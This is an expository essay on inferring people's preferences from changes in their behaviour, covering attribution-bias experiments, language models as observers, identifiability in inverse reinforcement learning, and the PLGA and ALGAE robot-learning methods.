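Participants may have had some reason to treat the assigned essays as evidence of what their writers believed. A writer could have refused or written something half-hearted, and one who complied still had to decide which arguments to use and how to put them. A fluent defense of Castro is a little more likely from someone who believes it. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) defend a view of this kind in *The "fundamental attribution error" is rational in an uncertain world*.

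How well this defense works depends on how strong the pressure was. Suppose 20% of students sympathize with Castro, and all of them would write a good essay defending him if an instructor asked. If two-thirds of the other students would do the same, reading such an essay raises the probability that its writer is a sympathizer from 20% to 27%. The probability would reach 50% only if just a quarter of the other students would write one. Participants who thought the writer had very little choice could hardly also believe that three-quarters of the other students would have refused or done a poor job.

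Jones and Harris tried to weaken the defense in the segregation study, where the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments for both sides, but the gap remained. However, the speaker was free to ignore the list, and Jones and Harris accept that the gap would probably disappear if someone simply read out a speech under strong pressure.

The clearest sign of a mistake comes from extra conditions in the debate study, in which speakers gave a balanced speech despite being told to take a side. Refusing to attack Castro when told to is real evidence of sympathy for him. Yet participants rated these speakers' sympathy for Castro at about 40, no higher than that of speakers who had defended him as instructed (41). If participants had given the instructions their proper weight, they would have rated the disobedient speakers well above the obedient ones.

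Participants' own opinions may also have affected their estimates. When the speech was pro-Castro and the speaker had no choice, participants who were more favorable to Castro tended to think the speaker was too. The correlation was 0.50 in the essay study and 0.93 in the debate study, though these groups had only ten and seven people. In the segregation study, only three of the eight conditions showed a clear correlation. All three had a Northern speaker, and in one of them he had chosen his side freely. People may rely on their own views when the evidence is ambiguous, but the samples are too small to establish this.

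This bias is consistent with Jern and colleagues' results because the two tasks gave observers different information. The candy cards showed everything the person could have chosen, while readers of an assigned essay had to infer what would have happened if the author had refused. Outside the laboratory, observers nearly always have to infer the alternatives. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* points out that what people conclude from seeing two friends share one burrito depends on what else they think the friends could have ordered, and that standard tests of these models leave out this inference about alternatives. An observer who weighs alternatives well can still misjudge a person's preferences by imagining options the person never had.

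### Language models as observers

Researchers have begun to give similar tasks to language models. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests whether a model can account for a constraint on someone's choice. If a simulated diner's route suggests a preference for Japanese food and the Japanese restaurant turns out to be closed, the model should infer that preference. It should not do so if the restaurant was open and the diner ate elsewhere. With step-by-step reasoning alone, a language model gave the preference a probability of only 11.9% when the restaurant was closed. Combining the language model with an explicit calculation like Jern and colleagues' gave a probability of 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open.

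In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five language models the same 47 choices that Jern and colleagues had used. Ranking all of them at once was too hard for one model, so each model compared them two at a time. GPT-4o's rankings matched people's most closely. When it reasoned step by step, its rankings had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. When it answered immediately, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51. The researchers ran these tests in the spring of 2024, and newer models may do better.

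A language model that agrees with people about someone's preferences may still be wrong about that person. The candy eaters were invented and had no real preferences, so neither the students nor the language models could be right or wrong about them. A model can also reach the same moral verdict as people while attributing different motives to the person it is judging, as *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes.

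Liu and colleagues also tested the models against real behavior, asking them to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 problems involving gambles. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The same model had agreed best with human observers about candy, but it greatly overestimated how consistently people choose the higher average payoff.

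Liu and colleagues think human observers make the same mistake. They cite an earlier study in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk, in either direction, than they were themselves, but they didn't ask people to predict choices between these gambles. Jern and colleagues' third experiment is compatible with this view, since observers can expect some noise in people's choices and still expect too little.

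Underestimating the noise in a person's choices makes a change in behavior look like stronger evidence than it is. In the earlier example of a switch from A to B, an observer who wrongly assumed that the person almost always chose A could overstate the evidence more than tenfold, even while applying Bayes's rule correctly.

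## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover from several environments

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer searches for the behavior that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Roboticists usually start from recorded demonstrations of a person doing a task, and they want the reward function because it can guide a machine in situations the person never demonstrated. Rawat and Rust mention self-driving cars that operate in places where nobody recorded any driving, using rewards inferred from human drivers elsewhere.

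Suppose an observer knows a person's policy, meaning how often the person takes each action in each state. Even if the person follows the logit choice rule exactly, the observer can't work out the reward function from one environment, but often can from two.

### One environment

An action brings an immediate reward and also affects what the person can do next. The value of a state, $v(s)$, is the total reward the person expects from that state onward, with each step of delay multiplying rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$. A person who follows the logit rule and plans ahead chooses with probabilities

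$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\lambda$ is the noise level, which is 1 divided by the scale. In this model, people vary their choices because they get a little value from variety, and $v(s)$ includes that value.

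Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy leaves $v$ completely open. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function $v$ at all. There is exactly one reward function that makes the policy optimal and $v$ the value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

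Every guess at $v$ therefore gives a different reward function that fits the behavior perfectly. This is because there are $nk$ rewards to find with $n$ states and $k$ actions, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That is $n$ too few to determine the rewards.

For example, suppose a person at a cold lake is either on the shore or in the water, and each minute they stay where they are or switch. On a calm day, there is a 10% chance after each minute that the lake closes for the day, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. The noise level is 1, and the person switches half the time in both states. The table shows two of the reward functions that explain this behavior.

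| | No preferences | Cold water, hot shower |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the shore | 0 | 0 |
| Get in | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the water | 0 | 1 |
| Get out | 0 | 10 |

Someone with the second reward function hates getting in, mildly enjoys swimming, and loves the hot shower afterward. Getting in has a reward of −9 and gives them a 90% chance of reaching a shower worth 10, so the expected total is 0. Swimming for another minute gives them 1 plus the same 90% chance, which is as good as getting out now. They are indifferent at every step, like someone who doesn't care about getting in, swimming, or the shower. In the formula, the first reward function gives a value of 6.9 in both states, and the second gives 6.9 on the shore and 16.9 in the water.

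Economists studying sequences of choices had encountered this earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a version of the result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. In that setting, the rewards for actions the person never takes are also undetermined.

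The ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the person follows the logit rule, all the reward functions that fit rank every possible policy in that environment in the same order. But they can rank policies very differently in an environment that is only slightly different. Multiplying the second column of the table by 100 gives rewards of −900, 100 and 1,000, which also fit the calm day. If the chance of closing rises from 10% to 11%, getting in now means a reward of −900 in return for an expected 890, and a person with these rewards would almost never do it. Someone with no preferences would carry on as before. Skalse and Abate prove that, quite generally, some reward function that fits the old environment is as wrong as possible about the new one, however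 small the change in the discount factor or in the effects of actions.

### Adding a second environment

On a stormy day, the lake has a 50% chance of closing after each minute. Someone with no preferences still switches half the time. For the person who likes the shower, getting in now loses 9 in reward for an expected gain of 5, so they do it only 2% of the time. Once in the water, they get out 98% of the time.

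The observer can now find the reward function, assuming it is the same on both days. Let $x$ be how much more valuable it is to be in the water than on the shore when the day is calm, and let $y$ be the same difference when it is stormy. By the formula, the reward for getting in, minus the reward for staying on the shore, equals the log odds of getting in minus the discounted value of being in the water. That is $0 - 0.9x$ on the calm day and $-4 - 0.5y$ on the stormy day. The two must be equal, so

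$$0.9x - 0.5y = 4$$

The observer can also compare the rewards for staying in the water and staying on the shore. The difference is $0.1x$ on the calm day and $-4 + 0.5y$ on the stormy day, so

$$0.5y - 0.1x = 4$$

Adding the two equations gives $0.8x = 8$, so $x = 10$ and $y = 10$. Compared with staying on the shore, getting in is worth −9, staying in the water 1, and getting out 10. This determines all four rewards up to a shared added constant, which can't affect any choice here.

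Any two different discount factors give a unique answer in this example, but if they are too close, a small error changes the answer a lot. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 on the right-hand side of the second equation changes $x$ by about 0.13. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes $x$ by 8.9. Some error is certain because observers estimate policies from a limited number of choices. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how such errors affect the estimated reward.

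The equations may also have no solution. If one reward function explains both days, a storm that lowers the odds of getting out must raise the odds of getting in, and vice versa. If the storm lowers both, no single reward function fits, and the observer knows that one of their assumptions is false.

### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues give a condition for the general case. Suppose the environments have discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and transition probabilities $T$ and $\tilde T$. The reward function is fixed up to a constant if the equations

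$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. We can think of $w$ and $\tilde w$ as changes to the observer's guesses about the two value functions. If the equations hold, both changes alter the reward function in the same way, so the altered reward still fits both environments. There is one equation for each combination of state and action, and only two unknowns for each state. The condition therefore tends to hold when the actions have varied enough effects.

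That condition is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into one that a computer can verify. Write $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ for the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, and $|S|$ for the number of states. The reward function is fixed up to a constant if and only if

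$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

If only the discount factor differs, it is enough to subtract each other action's table from the first action's table, stack the results, and check that the stacked matrix has rank $|S| - 1$. At the lake, "stay" minus "switch" gives a matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which has rank 1, as the condition requires for two states.

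Rolland and colleagues also show that some rewards cannot be recovered, no matter how many environments the observer has. Suppose the state includes whether the sun is shining, which the person cannot influence. They may enjoy sunshine, but they get that enjoyment whatever they do, so their choices don't reveal it. This matters if the observer later wants to predict whether the person would travel somewhere sunnier.

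Assuming more about the reward function makes it easier to find. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features, such as water temperature and minutes spent swimming, and give a similar rank condition for the weights. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere. How much these assumptions help depends on how accurate they are. For example, if the person cares about something missing from the list of features, the method can only attribute their behavior to the listed features.

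An observer who only wants to predict what someone will do, or to help them do it, may not need the exact reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two environments also leads to optimal behavior in a third. The choice of environments can matter more than the number of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid learns a reward that works in both. A learner taught only in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback, because the routes available in the second grid do not distinguish between rewards that lead to different behavior in the first.

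### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design environments needs surprisingly few of them to infer a person's rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study someone who always acts optimally and whose rewards depend only on which of $d$ states they are in. They separate two reasons the reward function might be unclear. First, the units of reward are arbitrary, since adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number never changes which actions are best. Second, the experiments so far do not distinguish between reward functions that really differ, and better experiments can fix this.

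If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh's procedure works as follows:

1. Put the states into pairs, and let the person in each state either stay or move to its partner. Their choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
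2. For every other state, let the person either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjust $\alpha$ for each state until the person is close to indifferent. If someone is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

The number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the error the experimenter will accept, as a fraction of the difference in reward between the worst and best states. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, the experimenter needs about 10 environments to find the best state, another 10 to find the worst, and 7 more to estimate the rewards of all the others.

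Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. In one maze, the subject takes the shortest path to square X, which passes through square Y. The subject may like Y too, or Y may just be on the way. The experimenter can test this by moving the walls so that X is at least 11 steps away and Y at most 4. If the subject then goes to Y, Y is rewarding as well, and the experimenter learns something about how rewarding it is. When the choice of mazes is limited, Amin and Singh recommend always picking the one that is sure to rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the subject does. This strategy needs modestly more mazes than the best possible one.

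They tested this with simulated subjects in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, every combination of maze and standard method they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5. The simulated subjects made no mistakes, but a real person would sometimes choose the worse of two states. One wrong answer early in the first stage could eliminate the true best state, so an experimenter would need to repeat each test.

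### Hard decisions can reveal more than easy ones

The gambles in Amin and Singh's second stage are informative because they make the person weigh one outcome against another. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, find the same advantage in ordinary decisions whose outcome is uncertain. Hardly anyone would quarantine a traveler who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly reliable test, so that decision doesn't show how a person weighs freedom against public health. If the traveler has symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently.

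In one model, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of $1-c$. The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. If a doctor following this rule treats patients at 30% but not at 20%, then $c$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient were obviously having a heart attack or obviously not, any value of $c$ would fit the doctor's decisions. Doubling the share of cases near the doctor's threshold halves the number of decisions an observer needs to see.

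Doctors can also judge badly, for example by ignoring one of the test results. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover $c$ in some such cases, even without knowing in advance which information the doctor ignores. But the observer has to know the true probabilities and be right about the kinds of mistake the doctor might make.

A mistake can reveal a preference that rational behavior would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person keeps away from a hole however much the nearby rewards are worth. An optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, which shows the observer which reward they value more. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, or they might conclude that the person doesn't mind falling in.

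### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation at the lake relied on four assumptions, and each corresponds to a rival explanation for a behavioral shift.

Inverse reinforcement learning from two environments assumes that the reward function is the same in both. If people find swimming in a storm exciting, their reward for swimming differs between a stormy day and a calm one. Preferences can also change slowly with a person's surroundings, as in the framework of Franklin and colleagues, so someone who moves to a new environment for a year may not bring the same preferences back. Observing the person alternately in both environments over the same period reduces this problem.

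*The observer knows what the person expects to happen.* Suppose the person who likes the shower thinks the chance of closing in a storm is 30%, when it is really 50%. They get in 12% of the time instead of 2%. An observer who assumes the person knows the true chance gets $x = 5$ and concludes that the person cares half as much about everything as they really do.

*The observer knows the noise level.* Assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred rewards if the error is the same on both days, but if the person's choices are noisier in storms, the observer can mistake the extra noise for a preference.

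*The person plans the way the model assumes.* Someone who thinks only one minute ahead would almost never get into the water on either day, because the shock is immediate and the shower comes later.

A third environment can reveal some wrong assumptions. If the lake has a 30% chance of closing, and the person knows this, the inferred rewards predict that they will get in 12% of the time. If they get in much more or less often, at least one assumption is wrong. However, some mistakes about how a person plans would pass this test and any other like it.

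### Why more environments cannot settle how a person plans

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann make this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. It has five steps:

1. A person's behavior comes from a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes all of the person's biases and limitations.
2. An observer sees only the behavior.
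3. For any reward function whatever, some planner would turn it into the observed behavior.
4. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward function are absurd.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about rewards or planning that they cannot get from the behavior itself.

One example is enough for the third step. A planner that always produces the observed behavior, whatever its reward function, is compatible with every reward function.

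The fourth step is more surprising, since scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by choosing a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three pairs that fit any behavior:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and does what the person does | Zero for everything |
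| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A program for any of these pairs needs to be only slightly longer than a program that produces the behavior. No pair that fits can be much simpler than that, since running the planner on its reward function produces the behavior. A sensible account of the person would also have to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes a lot of extra information, partly because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational.

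Additional environments do rule out some absurd pairs. The second row of the table describes a person who just does whatever they find immediately rewarding. With one reward function for both days, that person would act the same in a storm as in calm weather, but the person at the lake acts differently. The pair in the first row remains possible, because a planner that ignores rewards could still have a different habit for each kind of day. It need not contain a long list of habits, because a program could compute them all from the true planner and reward function and label the results as habits.

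One absurd pair, already mentioned for the drill, survives in every possible environment. Suppose one person perfectly maximizes a reward function $R$, and another perfectly minimizes $-R$. For any policy, the total expected reward under $-R$ is the total under $R$ with the sign reversed:

$$V_{-R}(\pi) = -V_R(\pi)$$

The policy with the lowest total under $-R$ is therefore the one with the highest total under $R$. This is true whatever effects the actions have and however strongly the person discounts, so the two people act alike everywhere. They also act alike if they make mistakes, because changing the sign of both the scale and the utilities in the logit rule leaves every probability the same. At the lake, the second person would love the cold shock, hate the hot shower, and usually do what they like least. They would get into the water 50% of the time on calm days and 2% on stormy ones,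 as before.

Preferring simpler explanations does not help here, because the reversed pair takes only two extra minus signs. This point does not depend on the conjecture about how complicated human irrationality is. A machine that accepted the reversed pair and tried to help the person would give them as much as it could of what they hate.

Inferring preferences can still be possible despite this argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim otherwise. People routinely agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Since the argument applies to people too, they must share assumptions beyond favoring simple explanations.

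### Assumptions that would be enough

A fairly weak assumption may be enough, namely that in every state the person takes the best action more often than any other. This rules out the reversed pair, since the person in that pair usually takes the worst action. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumption is true, an observer who uses the logit rule will correctly identify the best actions in that environment, even if the person's mistakes follow a completely different pattern. The observer still has to know the discount factor and the effects of each action.

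This does not reveal how much the person cares about anything. To rank all possible policies correctly, the observer needs the logit rule to be right about everything except the noise level. Skalse and Abate show that if the observer instead assumes the person always chooses perfectly, and this is wrong in any way, the observer is not guaranteed to find even the best actions. Systematic errors can also break the weaker assumption. For example, a diner who usually gives in to donuts, although the cafe would be better for them overall, takes the worse action more often than the better one.

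Another approach is to learn how a person plans from tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who blames impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An observer who has seen the student underestimate how long other tasks with a clear goal take can make a better guess about what the student wants.

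Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who moved around a grid and had biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and giving in to temptation. They first trained a neural network to predict routes from known rewards. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it produce the routes the simulated people took in new tasks. A second version used no known rewards and started from the assumption that people plan almost optimally.

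In experiments from 2019, learning how people plan worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions about the person did better overall. This loss is unrelated to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and a better network could reduce it.

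Shah's approach answers the argument by adding assumptions. An observer who knows the rewards can tell whether the person tends to get what they want or to avoid it, which rules out the reversed pair. But the observer needs some other reason to think they know those rewards, such as having paid the person for reaching a target. They also have to assume that the person plans the same way in the new task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different rules of thumb for different activities. For example, someone who always underestimates how long a paper will take to write may accurately estimate how long a train journey will take.

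### How much damage a wrong model does

No observer will have a perfect model of how someone plans, and Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong model can lead to very wrong inferred rewards. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what the actions do, however slightly, there are always some cases in which the inferred reward is far from the true one. This is true of any model in the large class they study, which includes the logit rule.

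Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the policy itself, but this proof relies on people who care very little about anything. Such people act in nearly the same way whatever their preferences are, so a tiny error can reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate accept that such people are probably rare and that excluding them would be natural.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too can construct a case where inference fails badly, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but has a true reward far from the inferred one. They can do this for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, but the person has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

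They then show that such disasters cannot happen if behavior responds to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Write $\theta$ for the numbers that describe the reward function. Under this condition,

$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the observer's estimate, $\theta^*$ is the truth, $D$ measures how far the assumed policy is from the person's real one, and $c$ is larger when behavior depends more strongly on the reward. An observer who improves the model of the person therefore also tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

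The guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on $D$ for someone who misjudges what their actions will do. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a total error of 0.01 in the person's probabilities allows $D$ to be as large as 8. A model that picked one of the four actions at random would never have a $D$ above 1.4. The experimental results are more encouraging, since the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the size of the bias in grids where simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future.

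Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could infer the wrong location. The estimates improved steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect flying toward the way people actually flew.

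The two sets of results are compatible because they answer different questions. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and look for the worst case. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model of the person were right, which excludes the ambiguity that causes the worst cases at the lake. In Lunar Lander, the observer also had to find only one number. Someone who infers preferences from everyday behavior has to find many more, and the optimistic results apply only if they have watched the person in environments different enough to tell the possible preferences apart.

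## A robot learning method that treats changed behavior as a clue

A robot that learns by copying people can't easily identify which features of a scene matter. Someone who shows it how to throw away a can may be demonstrating how to carry cans, how to reach a particular corner of the room, or how to use a bin. After only a few examples, the robot may also learn to rely on something irrelevant, such as a shirt that was on the floor each time. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed a partial solution called Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction (PLGA), which uses changes in a person's behavior to infer preferences the person didn't mention.

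### How the method works

PLGA builds on an earlier method that simplifies what the robot sees. Software lists the objects in a camera image, a language model picks the ones that matter for the instruction, and the robot ignores the rest. If the instruction is "throw away the can", the language model would keep the can and the bin but drop the shirt and the drill.

The trip with the shirt and the trip with the drill then look the same to the robot, although the person took a different path on each. The robot learns by minimizing the average squared difference between its actions and the person's, so when the same input goes with two different actions, it learns their average. If half the demonstrations go straight and half swing a meter to the left, the robot learns to swing half a meter to the left every time, which might take it over the edge of the drill.

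PLGA searches for conflicts of this kind and tries to resolve them:

1. Take two demonstrations of the same instruction $\ell$, with paths $\tau$ and $\tau'$ and starting scenes $s$ and $s'$.
2. Flag the pair if the paths are far apart but the simplified descriptions match:
$$\|\tau - \tau'\|^2 > \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad f(s,\ell) = f(s',\ell)$$
Here $f$ is the earlier method's simplification, and $\kappa$ is a threshold that the researchers set at about 0.2.
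3. For a flagged pair, tell a language model which objects the scenes share, which objects differ, and that the person took different paths. Ask it which preferences are most likely to have caused the change, with a score for each.
4. Accept the preference with the highest score if the language model is fairly sure. Otherwise, ask the person.
5. Ask the language model again which objects matter, this time including the preference, and train the robot on the new descriptions.

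Peng and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, as the language model. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its scores, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and set the threshold at 1. With natural logarithms, four preferences scored at 0.25 each give an entropy of 1.39, so the robot would ask the person. Scores of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.61, so it would accept the first preference.

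If that preference is "avoid electronics", the drill stays in the description and the shirt still drops out. A laptop would also stay in, even if the robot had never encountered one, so the robot might avoid laptops too.

### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA on a simulated robot arm that picked things up, put them down, or swept them into a container. Each of these three tasks had three versions, each with a different unstated preference, such as choosing a ripe tomato, keeping a mug off electronics, or sweeping around a hot stove. For each of the nine preferences, a script produced 20 demonstrations, half in scenes with the relevant feature and half in scenes without it. The researchers then tested the robot on five scenes drawn from a wider range than its training scenes.

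PLGA generally did better than both the earlier method and learning from the full image. The gain was statistically significant for four of the nine preferences. If PLGA made no difference and the nine tests were independent, the chance of four or more significant results would be less than one in a thousand, so PLGA probably does help with some preferences. Results for the other five varied too much to tell whether it helped.

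However, the researchers chose preferences that they expected a language model to guess, and they decided which objects counted as correct. They also didn't test a version in which GPT-4 guesses hidden preferences without being told that the behavior changed. GPT-4 might well suggest keeping food away from a hot stove after reading only the instruction and the list of objects. The experiments are evidence that guessing hidden preferences helps, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from knowing that the behavior changed.

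The second experiment, with 12 participants, used preferences that are harder to guess, such as a favorite food. Participants found it less frustrating and easier to describe a preference in their own words than to specify every relevant feature, which Peng and colleagues say is unsurprising. Robots trained on the described preferences also did better than robots trained without asking participants. The best of the other methods was the earlier one, which ignores preferences, so GPT-4's own guesses about these personal preferences seem to have helped little.

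Participants in this study read background stories and stated preferences but gave no demonstrations. The study therefore supports asking people what they want, but it doesn't test whether changes in a real person's behavior reveal what that person wants.

The third experiment used the trips with the shirt and the drill, in which a person steered Spot, a four-legged robot. After training with PLGA, the robot went around a laptop and walked across a pair of pants, although neither object had appeared in the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues report that the robot completed its tasks consistently and that most failures happened when the software described an object badly, but they give no success rates. They also assumed that the person wanted to avoid electronics, so the test could show only whether the robot would find a preference they had chosen.

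### The flagging rule and the rival explanations

When PLGA flags a pair, it assumes that a hidden preference caused the change. Any of the rival explanations could produce the same pair, and PLGA does not collect the information that would help tell them apart.

| Possible reason for the detour | What PLGA would need to know |
|---|---|
| Chance | How much the person's paths vary when the scene stays the same |
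| Limited ability or extra effort | What the person or robot can step over, and how much work each route takes |
| False belief | Whether the person thinks the drill is running |
| Inattention | Whether the person noticed the shirt |
| A frame, such as tape on the floor | Which way the person goes without the tape |
| A changed preference | When each demonstration took place |

The easiest problem to see in the rule itself is that it has no baseline for how much a person's behavior varies by chance. If someone takes two very different paths through exactly the same scene, the simplified descriptions match, so PLGA flags the pair and prompts GPT-4 for the preference that explains the change in behavior, even though nothing in the scene changed.

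Even a low rate of such accidents could produce many false flags. Twenty demonstrations make 190 pairs, so if 5% of pairs exceed the distance threshold by chance, PLGA could flag nine or ten of them even when the person has no relevant preference. The scripted demonstrators in the simulation never made mistakes, so the experiments could not reveal this problem. An easy improvement would be to measure how much a person's paths usually differ in matching scenes, and flag only pairs that differ clearly more than that.

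PLGA also does not account for how the behavior changed. The input to GPT-4 includes the fact that the paths differed, but not whether the person moved away from the drill or toward it, so someone who walked over to admire the drill would lead to the same question as someone who avoided it. Peng and colleagues left the paths out because movement is hard to describe in words, and they list this as a limitation.

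### A detour that PLGA would misread

Suppose the person steering Spot doesn't mind if it steps on electronics, but knows it trips over hard objects of a certain height. They steer it over the shirt and around the drill. PLGA flags the pair, and GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" a score of 0.8, "avoid sharp tools" 0.15 and "keep the floor tidy" 0.05. Since the entropy of these scores is below 1, PLGA accepts "avoid electronics" without asking anyone.

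The robot would then detour around a phone cable it could easily step over, but walk straight into a wooden block and fall. The test with the laptop and the pants would not reveal the mistake, because the laptop is both electronic and hard, like the drill, and the pants are soft, like the shirt. A block of wood the size of the drill would have been a more informative test object.

GPT-4's score of 0.8 also overstates how sure the robot should be. Peng and colleagues ask GPT-4 only for preferences and require the scores to add up to 1, so it cannot give any weight to the possibility that no preference was involved. With the earlier figures for someone who may be unable to step over the drill, a single detour raises the probability of a preference from 0.3 to 0.56. Even if GPT-4 is right that such a preference has an 80% chance of being about electronics, the probability of "avoid electronics"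 is only 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.45.

Adding answers such as "the robot can't cross it" and "no particular reason" to the question would help. But GPT-4's estimates of how likely each answer was would still be guesses, because its input doesn't include repeated trips or what the robot can climb over. A newer language model would lack the same information.

Asking the person partly solves this problem, because they can say that they were worried about the robot tripping. PLGA rightly includes this step, but it asks only when GPT-4 gives no candidate preference a high score. In the misread detour, one preference did score high, and the mistake was to assume that any preference had caused the detour. The robot would do better to ask before acting on any inference that would have serious consequences if wrong, even when the likeliest answer has a high score.

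### Comparing a person's path with the robot's own

Later methods from overlapping groups of researchers use more information about what the person did. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, compare each demonstration with the path that the robot would have chosen in the same scene. Their method, ALGAE, works in a loop:

1. The robot plans its best path using the features it already knows about.
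2. A language model compares this path with the person's and names one feature that could explain the difference, such as distance from the laptop.
3. The language model writes code to calculate the feature, and inverse reinforcement learning estimates how much weight the person gives it.
4. The loop repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

The language model's input now shows whether the person moved toward an object or away from it. Comparing paths within one scene also helps account for differences in effort. If a table blocks the direct route and the robot already takes tables into account, the robot's path should go around it too, so the person's detour no longer looks like a sign of a hidden preference.

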